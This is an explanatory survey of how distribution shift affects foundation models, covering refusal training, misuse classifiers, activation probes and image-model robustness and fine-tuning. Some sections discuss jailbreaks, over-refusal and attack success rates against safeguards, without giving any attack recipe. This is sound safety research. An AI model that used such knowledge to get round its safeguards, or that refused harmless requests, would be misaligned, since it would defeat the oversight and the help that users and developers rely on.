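# Robustness of foundation models to distribution shift and its relation to misuse safeguards

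## What is distribution shift, and what does it have to do with preventing misuse?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Today's chatbots and coding agents are built on such models. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It has long caused machine learning systems that did well in testing to do worse in another country, with other users, or a year later.

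Developers train models to decline requests for help with misuse such as cyberattacks, but some users find ways around that training. Aditi Raghunathan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that the problem of preventing misuse largely overlaps with that of distribution shift, because developers use far less data to teach a model what to decline than to teach it everything else.

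### How much data goes into each stage

Foundation models are distinctive because nobody designs them for a single task, according to Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, which may take several steps, developers train the same network further on selected examples of the behavior they want. They then deploy the model to the public or to paying customers.

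Most developers keep the amounts to themselves. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, since it released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these figures for the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which reasons in writing before it answers:

| Stage | Material | Amount | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, scientific PDFs and similar sources | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | – |
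| Midtraining | Selected code, mathematics and general knowledge | 100 billion tokens | – |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 100 billion tokens | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 2,253,916 examples | 86,224 (3.8%) |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 prompts | 11,881 (5.9%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at tasks, each given a score | 104,869 prompts | no such category |

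The table understates how lopsided the training is, because examples and tokens are different units. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the fine-tuning of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, the fine-tuning data is 37.5 billion tokens, about a third of 1% of the 11.2 trillion tokens used before fine-tuning. Safety examples are only a small part of the fine-tuning data.

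Users of a deployed model write whatever they like, in any language, so its inputs don't come from a fixed dataset. A model that works as an agent also reads web pages, files and error messages that its developers never saw.

### Measuring a shift

Let *x* stand for an input, *y* for the correct output and *f* for the model. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the model's output is: in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the training data come from a distribution *P*, the model's expected loss, its average over everything *P* might produce, is

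$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Deployment data come from some other distribution *Q*, with expected loss

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Distribution shift means that the data a model encounters in use come from a different distribution, *Q*, than its training data, *P*. The effect on performance is the model's loss on *Q* minus its loss on *P*, which may be large, zero or even negative. Researchers call data from *P* in-distribution and data from *Q* out-of-distribution.

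Suppose a model gets 2% of questions wrong in English and 30% wrong in Swahili. On test data that are 99% English, its expected loss is about 2.3%. If half of its users write in Swahili, the loss is 16%. The model has not changed, and the test accurately measured its loss on the test distribution *P*, but the deployment distribution *Q* is different. If loss is between 0 and 1, the gap between the two expected losses cannot exceed the total variation distance between *P* and *Q* (the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event). But when deployment consists mostly of inputs that training almost never contained, this distance is close to 1, so the bound allows almost any gap.

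A low loss under *P* also makes it harder to compare models' robustness, because a model that does better on familiar data usually does better on unfamiliar data too. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

*P* and *Q* can differ in the inputs, in the correct answers, or in both. Yang and colleagues call a shift in the inputs alone covariate shift and a shift in the correct answers concept shift. Raghunathan's slides in *Rethinking fine-tuning to mitigate feature distortion* give an example of the first: a driving system trained on pedestrians in crosswalks encounters jaywalkers. What the system learned about the correct answers still holds, because jaywalkers are pedestrians too. Yang and colleagues illustrate the second with the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model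 trained before 2023 may well answer Paris Saint-Germain, but the correct answer is now Inter Miami. More varied data with the old labels can help the driving system recognize jaywalkers, but it can't correct the answer about Messi because those labels are now wrong.

Safeguards face both kinds of shift. New phrasings of a forbidden request are a shift in the inputs, and a change of policy is a shift in the correct answer. For example, Anthropic announced tighter limits in September 2026 on biological research that could also be used for weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported Biological Weapons* (2026). After a policy change, a safeguard may need to block requests that it was previously right to allow.

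The other distinction is between natural shifts, which nobody designed to cause errors, and adversarial shifts, which are chosen by somebody who wants the model to fail. Raghunathan gave an example of each in a 2023 interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Medical models trained in some hospitals do worse in others that have slightly different equipment or patients. Small stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. She also mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

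The formula above averages the loss over *Q*, which suits a hospital better than a system under attack. An attacker who can choose the input cares about the worst-case loss, the highest loss on any input available to them. Conversely, Raghunathan noted in the 2023 keynote *Beyond Adversaries* that many real-world shifts fit no convenient "threat model", meaning a stated limit on what an adversary may change. Defenses built around such a limit therefore may not help with those shifts.

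### Three safeguards and two errors

Here, a safeguard is any trained mechanism meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model itself to decline such requests, and the safety examples in the Olmo table serve that purpose. A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. An activation probe is much smaller and reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token, so it can check for harm at every token with little extra computation. Developers often stack these mechanisms, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes, hoping that one catches what another misses.

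All of them can err in two directions. They can let a harmful request through, or they can block a harmless one, which is over-refusal. Write *m* for the share of harmful requests that a safeguard misses, *o* for the share of harmless requests that it blocks, and π for the share of all requests that are harmful. Counting each error as a loss of 1, the expected loss is

$$R = \pi m + (1-\pi)\,o.$$

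If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a safeguard that never blocks anything has an expected loss of only 0.01%, even though it prevents no misuse. Safety researchers therefore report separately how often a safeguard allows harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. When they test a safeguard with deliberate attempts at misuse, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output.

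A classifier or probe produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces *m* but increases *o*, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe of about 350,000 trainable parameters for Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless but difficult agent sessions in a test set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in sessions held back from training. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that was given the text instead of Beam's activations, caught 72.7%.

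In the same work, the researchers replayed attacks that testers had devised against Beam, and the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% with the probe in place. The testers had adapted their attacks to Beam but had no chance to adapt them to the probe, so the lower figure is best read as performance against known kinds of attack.

A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, though ordinary traffic is also easier to classify than the sessions that Alfano and colleagues chose. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares systems with thresholds that produce a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Even that rate would stop about a thousand conversations in a million. The comparison also gives a reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier, since their errors are more independent than those of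 two separate classifiers.

Developers choose a threshold using data from *P*, so either error rate can change under *Q*. An (2025), in *Building Reliable AI Under Distribution Shifts*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, traces failures of both kinds to distribution shift. Safety-trained models refused harmless prompts because they had learned to draw the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place. Models could also become less safe when they looked up documents before answering, a setting their developers had not originally trained them for. Google researchers conclude in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that distribution shift "remains a difficult problem" for probes and for classifiers built on language models.

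### Raghunathan's thesis

In *Robust machine learning with foundation models*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, Raghunathan said that foundation models invent legal cases, produce toxic text and can be jailbroken, and that such vulnerabilities "often stem from distribution shifts". Developers pretrain a model on broad data but then adapt or align it with limited fine-tuning data, and the result "often fails to generalize beyond the narrow training distribution". Applied to misuse, her claim is that many safeguard failures, though not necessarily all, come from adapting broadly pretrained models with limited data.

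The idea grew out of work that had little to do with misuse. In November 2022 Schmidt Futures (2022), a philanthropic initiative of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, named Aditi Raghunathan one of fifteen early career fellows in its AI2050 program, each eligible for up to $300,000 over two years. The project description on Schmidt Sciences' profile page *Aditi Raghunathan* covers robust AI in general, including cars that meet unexpected construction zones, health systems that meet new patients or equipment, and "graceful rather than precipitous degradation" under attack. Papers on jailbreaking and attacks against AI agents appear only among the later outputs.

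In the 2023 interview, Raghunathan called fine-tuning a feature because it lets developers correct a model, and a bug because the model tends to specialize too much and lose abilities it had. She connected fine-tuning to safety that December in *Robust Machine Learning with Foundation Models* (Raghunathan, 2023), a talk with the same title as the later one. Pretrained knowledge "can be hard to get rid of", she said, so relying too heavily on fine-tuning for safety is perilous. A plausible explanation for both problems is that fine-tuning controls behavior well only near its own examples, so useful abilities may suffer elsewhere as a side effect, and a request that looks different enough from those examples can still elicit harmful knowledge.

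In *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale* (April 2026), Raghunathan went further, arguing that attempts to add reliability after the fact fail because standard training entangles everything a model learns in the same neurons. If that is right, more and better fine-tuning data would not fix the underlying problem, which would require changing how the model learns in the first place.

### What would count for and against it

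Several predictions follow from the 2024 version. Safeguards should fail more often the less a request resembles the safety examples. In one such pattern, called mismatched generalization, a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. Adding variety to the safety examples should reduce failures even on kinds of request that the new examples do not include. Some methods from robust fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a task while preserving its accuracy on shifted data, should also lower attack success rates without raising over-refusal.

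*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model so that its internal features on unusual inputs move closer to those on familiar ones. When used for safety, the method suppressed jailbreaks, and over-refusal fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. The researchers also applied it to a natural shift, questions about error-ridden speech transcripts, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.45% to 58.33%. Accuracy on clean text also rose, from 59.97% to 67.88%, so the gap between clean and garbled text shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6, and most of the gain was general improvement at the task. Because the researchers trained for the two problems separately, their results show that one technique can help with both, but leave open whether a model made robust to bad transcripts would be any harder to jailbreak.

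It would count against the thesis if models failed on plainly worded requests of the same kinds that fill the safety data, or if attackers succeeded just as often no matter how varied that data became. The problem may also lie in deciding what counts as harmful, which no amount of data settles by itself; Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan titled a 2024 paper from the AI2050 project *Jailbreaking is best solved by definition*.

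Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data had no safety category, yet the model's score on its developers' safety evaluation rose from 65.3 before that stage to 68.8 after it, and to 83.6 when they ran the stage for longer. Some safety-related prompts may have been included in the general chat data, and a fixed evaluation is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar requests. Still, the size of the safety dataset evidently does not by itself determine how safe a model will be. The probe for Beam learned from over a million labeled passages, but all of them were about cyber misuse, so "limited" in Raghunathan's thesis has to mean narrow at least as much as small.

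The claim that safeguards fail because of distribution shift risks being true by definition. Any prompt that defeats a safeguard differs in some respect from the training examples, and one can always call that difference a shift afterwards. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to specify which requests are far from the training data before they count the failures.

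## How robust does broad pretraining make a model?

Broad pretraining has made image models far more robust than earlier ones, but much of the gain comes from training data that already contained the kinds of image that were supposed to be unfamiliar. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers. Researchers had built several shifted test sets for these classifiers by 2020, a year before the release of CLIP, the best-known broadly pretrained image model. They had therefore defined the shifts before they could see where CLIP failed.

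### Accuracy on the line

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. In 2019 researchers collected a second test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*). People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images were not simply harder to recognize.

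The accuracy losses followed a regular pattern. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found that accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. Newer architectures did better on ImageNetV2, but only by as much as their higher ImageNet accuracy predicted. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar patterns in satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. After they rescaled both accuracies, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy across 219 models. On the datasets where they varied model size, training time and the amount of training data from the same source, accuracy under shift changed only as much as the linear fit predicted.

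To calculate effective robustness, researchers first fit such a line to a group of ordinary models. This baseline function, β, takes a model's accuracy *x* on the original test set and predicts its accuracy on the shifted one. Since accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, the trend is straight only after a transformation such as the logit:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

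The effective robustness of a model *f* is its actual accuracy on the shifted data minus the predicted one:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the fit predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the original test set will get 60% on the shifted one. If the model gets 72% there, its effective robustness is 12 percentage points. If another model gets 80% on the shifted set but the fit predicted 79%, its effective robustness is only 1 point.

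A model with higher effective robustness can still be less accurate under distribution shift. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighboring video frames. But for ResNet-50, a common architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points because it lowered accuracy in general.

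Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help with natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but it added only about 1 to 2 points for the most accurate classifiers. One classifier pretrained on 300 million images still fell slightly below the line.

Under some shifts, models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data do not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumors in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and irrelevant features can even reverse the correlation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse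 on shifted data. In such cases effective robustness has no sensible baseline, and developers have to test on the new data itself.

### What CLIP achieved

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, so that an image's numbers would be closer to those of its own text than to those of other texts. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and CLIP picks the description whose numbers are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP isn't trained on ImageNet's labeled examples.

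The accuracies below, for one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's CLIP, come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*:

| Test set | What it contains | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original photographs | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by the same procedure | 56.0% |
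| ObjectNet | Objects in random positions, seen from random angles | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 31.4% |

ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only some of the 1,000 classes, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the ImageNet score.

A better comparison is with a standard classifier that does equally well on ImageNet. OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with one such classifier, ResNet-101, which makes five times as many mistakes on natural shifts as on ImageNet. In the lecture *Distribution shift, multimodal models*, Schmidt (2023), who helped develop the measure of effective robustness, reports that CLIP beat ResNet-101 by 6, 35, 40, 51 and 74 points on five shifted test sets. ImageNet-A exaggerates any advantage over a ResNet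 because it contains only photographs that a closely related model had got wrong. Still, earlier work had found improvements of only a point or two. OpenAI reported that zero-shot classification with its CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, but most of the benefit disappeared when it adapted CLIP to ImageNet's training data.

The paper also reported that CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy benchmark on which a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels did better. When OpenAI searched CLIP's training data, it found almost no images that resembled those digits.

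### Diverse data or familiar test sets?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, and any of them might have made it robust. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Earlier experiments with random subsets of a dataset | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions instead of class labels | Training both ways on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs | Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line |
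| Wording of the class descriptions | Over a hundred variations | No gain beyond what lower accuracy would explain |
| Training by matching pairs | Several such methods, applied to ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
| Where the images come from | Training on Flickr photographs without a language model | Effective robustness close to CLIP's |

In the Flickr experiment, Fang and colleagues pretrained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. They concluded that the variety of the training images produces the robustness, and that captions help indirectly by letting developers gather varied images without labeling them by hand.

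If the same holds for safety training, more examples from the same few sources would make a safeguard more accurate on familiar requests but no more robust. That would fit the reading of Raghunathan's thesis in which "limited" data means narrow data.

Architecture may matter a little as well. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLIP's usual networks with a different type and compared the new model with conventional ones trained on the same 12 million image-text pairs. The new model averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, against 33.2% for the best conventional one. But it also did better on a broad set of ordinary classification tasks, so the two-point gain may reflect generally higher accuracy.

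If the variety of its training data made CLIP robust, the model may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or the data may have included images like those in the tests. OpenAI did not release the data, so other researchers trained their own CLIP models on LAION, a public collection of images and text from the web.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP's robustness comes from training on images that closely resemble the test images. They combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training photographs. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they then deleted every image that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. This removed 8.3 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the model kept an effective robustness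 of roughly 31 points. Training images that closely resembled the test images evidently explained little of CLIP's success.

A year later, several of the same researchers found a gap in that test. Deleting a sketch of a dog because it resembles a test image leaves sketches of other animals in the data, and a model can learn from those how sketches depict things. By their count, LAION still contained around 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions after images resembling those in six test sets were removed. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set out to remove all renditions (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labeled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to select 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs.

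A CLIP model trained only on these photographs scored 17.8% on test sets of renditions, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. On most rendition tests, the photographs-only model's accuracy stayed at about 0.4 times the other's as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. On test sets of photographs, it scored 39.7%, slightly more than the other model's 37.0%. The two models also had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

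Most of CLIP's ability to recognize drawings thus came from training on drawings. Photographs helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs is harder to explain. A similar experiment would have to remove all web photographs of the same kind as those in ImageNet-A, but according to the 2023 study, it is unclear what that kind would be.

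This is consistent with the finding that varied data made CLIP robust, but it limits how much robustness one can expect from variety. Someone who wants a model to recognize sketches can be satisfied that it trained on sketches, but that coverage doesn't help with inputs missing from the data, as CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits shows.

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of the original test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on Flickr photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. The Flickr models looked more robust when the original test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from the Flickr collection. A model tends to do worse on a test set from a source it never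 trained on, which lowers the score the fit predicts for it on the shifted data. The model then beats that prediction without being any better at handling shifts.

Shi and colleagues proposed using both original test sets at once. With *x* and *y* as a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

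In one comparison of ordinary classifiers on small images, this correction reduced the apparent effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. The advantage of CLIP-like models also shrank. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a similar result. With the Flickr collection as the original distribution, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest. These corrections affect the explanation for why CLIP does well under shift, but they don't lower its accuracy on sketches. For someone choosing a model, accuracy on the data they expect to encounter is more useful than effective robustness.

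### Recent audits

Work from 2025 and 2026 has examined the remaining errors more closely. One suspected cause was the picture's background. CLIP models do worse on CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animals photographed against unusual backgrounds, than on the same animals in common settings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps of more than 5% for all the CLIP models it covers. For some of them, isolating the animal from its background barely changed the gap, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the difference to camera angle, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

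CLIP also makes mistakes because of language. *From What to How* (2025) catalogs more than 220 failure cases, some caused by ambiguous words such as "crane" and others by text in the image. Larger models did better. CLIP relied less on misleading visual associations than conventional classifiers did, but it handled ambiguous words and text in images worse, so training on captions seems to have replaced some weaknesses with others. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) used CLIP models to search about a million video frames with 190 queries. Paraphrasing a query changed the results considerably, and even adding a period at the end could change their order. These variations are natural distribution shifts, since users word the same request differently.

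Training against one kind of shift can make a model worse under another. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, including versions of CLIP fine-tuned to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels. The fine-tuned versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2, a newer model of a similar type, did best overall. Two of the audit's three kinds of test used images designed to mislead, so only the ImageNet-A result provides much evidence about natural shift, and its photographs were chosen for their difficulty.

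The newest models appear in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026). The study used generated pictures that were unusual but still showed the right object. A language model added a detail to a caption, an image generator drew the scene, and an object detector checked that the labeled object was present. The researchers kept the surviving picture that was hardest for a relatively weak model, then repeated the process. After three rounds, a plain photograph of a dragonfly might have become a dragonfly on a teacup by a pond, with tiny planets circling it.

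On generated images with added details, accuracy fell by about 45% in image classification and by about 23% when eight models from families such as Qwen, Gemma and Muse answered questions about pictures. Without the added details, accuracy on generated images fell by at most about one point, so the images being artificial does not alone explain the failures. Some scenes were hard for many models. For example, three models that were not used to select the pictures scored 11.9 points lower when the added detail was a hot-air balloon than on other versions of the same scene.

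The overall drops probably overstate the problem. People checked 699 generated images and found 79 that the detector had accepted although the labeled object was missing, about one in six of all the images it accepted. Choosing the hardest pictures probably makes such errors more common. It also makes the drops closer to a worst case than to an average over what users would upload. Neither this study nor the audit by Jia and colleagues tested Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the error rates of the strongest systems may differ.

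Sivakumar and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes or to handle shifts in style. Neither kind did significantly better on the new pictures than a classifier with standard training.

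## Why does fine-tuning reduce robustness, and which methods preserve it?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to a narrow set of examples, usually without checking how the changes affect its behavior on other inputs. CLIP lost most of its robustness advantage this way when OpenAI adapted it to ImageNet. Researchers have since found ways to preserve and sometimes increase the robustness of image classifiers using few extra resources. Fine-tuned language models also lose abilities, though partly for other reasons, and the remedies tend to require more resources.

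### Feature distortion

An image classifier consists of a large network that turns a picture into features (a list of numbers describing it) and a final layer, the head, that turns the features into a score for each class. To adapt a pretrained classifier to new classes, developers usually attach a new head with random weights. They can then train either only the head, which is called linear probing, or the whole network, which is called full fine-tuning.

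Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten natural shifts, such as satellite images from other continents. They also tried training the head first and then the whole network, a combination they abbreviate to LP-FT. The average accuracies were:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
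|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Most of the 6.9-point gap comes from three tests where linear probing led by about 18 to 24 points: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and one in which models trained on sketches had to recognize photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that most closely imitate the original data, one of which is ImageNetV2.

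To explain the loss, Kumar and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model, *f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*, in which the matrix *B* computes the features and the vector *v* is the head. Let the rows of *X* be the training inputs and *Y* the correct outputs. The squared error on the training data has this gradient with respect to *B*:

$$\nabla_B \lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2 = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Each training step changes *B* by a multiple of this matrix. If a direction *u* is orthogonal to every training input, then *Xu* = 0, so the gradient times *u* is also zero and the features *Bu* keep their pretrained values. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of inputs orthogonal to it. The head is applied to both kinds of features but is trained only on the changed ones.

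A small example shows how full fine-tuning can reduce robustness. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the pretrained feature is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the correct output is twice the feature. The head is a single multiplier that starts at 0 and should ideally end at 2. In all the training examples *x*₂ is 0, so fine-tuning leaves the feature's weight on *x*₂ at 1. It raises both the head and the weight on *x*₁ until their product is 2. With very small steps, the head ends at about 1.25 and the weight on *x*₁ at about 1.6, so the model computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It gets every training example right, but for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 it outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

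Linear probing can change only the head, so the head reaches 2 and the model gets every input right. If full fine-tuning starts from that head, the training error is already zero and the weights don't change. LP-FT uses this idea by starting fine-tuning from a good head, so the features need to change much less.

The analysis makes precise the idea that fine-tuning controls behavior well only near the examples it trains on. In this simplified setting, fine-tuning from a random head never passes through a model that does as well as linear probing on shifted data, which implies that stopping early will not help. Kumar and colleagues checked this on real networks by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best results on the shifted test data. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

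The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy loss. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar features moved more, as predicted, but in the simplified model the shifted features would not move at all, and they moved almost 90% as far. LP-FT, which trains the head first, moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009 respectively, so it clearly preserves the features.

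Preserving pretrained features makes sense only if they are good. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a less capable pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted animal photographs, 71% to 66%. LP-FT needs about as much computation as full fine-tuning, because training the head is quick, but it can be less accurate on familiar data. On satellite images from the training region, it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning.

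### Averaging the weights

A randomly initialized head cannot fully explain the loss of robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet, starting with a head built from CLIP's text embeddings of the class descriptions. Fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. It may have distorted the pretrained features somewhat, since that head was not ideal for ImageNet either.

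Their remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves the training procedure alone. After fine-tuning, it averages each weight in the network with the value the weight had before:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{finetuned}}.$$

At α = 0 this is the pretrained model and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Test set | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
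|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

The model averaged halfway between the two (α = 0.5) beats both on every test set. Picking one of the two at random for each image would give only 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. As α increases from 0 to 1, both accuracies rise and then fall. ImageNet accuracy falls only slightly from its peak, while accuracy under shift falls by almost 9 points. The best α for ImageNet gives 87.1% and the best α for the shifted sets gives 77.4%, so 0.5 is close to optimal for both.

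It is surprising that averaging the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version works, because averaging two networks trained from different random values usually produces one that does no better than guessing. The pretrained and fine-tuned networks seem to lie in the same region of possible weights, with accurate networks all along the straight line between them. It is still not known why the networks along that line are better than those at its ends.

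The explanation is clearer when developers fine-tune only the head, because averaging the weights is then mathematically the same as averaging the two models' scores. The models make different mistakes, and each tends to have a wider margin between its top two scores on the kind of data it handles better. So when they disagree, the averaged model follows the pretrained model on most shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

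Averaging also protects against a poor choice of learning rate, which tests on familiar data can miss. In one comparison, two learning rates a factor of ten apart produced models that differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

WiSE-FT adds no computation during training or use, and trying another α requires no retraining. But it needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, which rules out networks with a new random head. The user also has to choose α, usually without shifted data to test on. Wortsman and colleagues tested the method only on image classification.

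### Fine-tuning with the pretraining objective

CLIP's pretraining matches pictures with texts, but standard fine-tuning discards the text network and trains the image network to score a fixed list of classes. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the original objective instead. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and trains both networks to match pictures with captions. Write *f*(*I*) for the numbers that represent an image and *g*(*T*) for those that represent a text, both scaled to length 1. For image *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, the loss is

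$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(f(I_i)\cdot g(T_j)\big)}.$$

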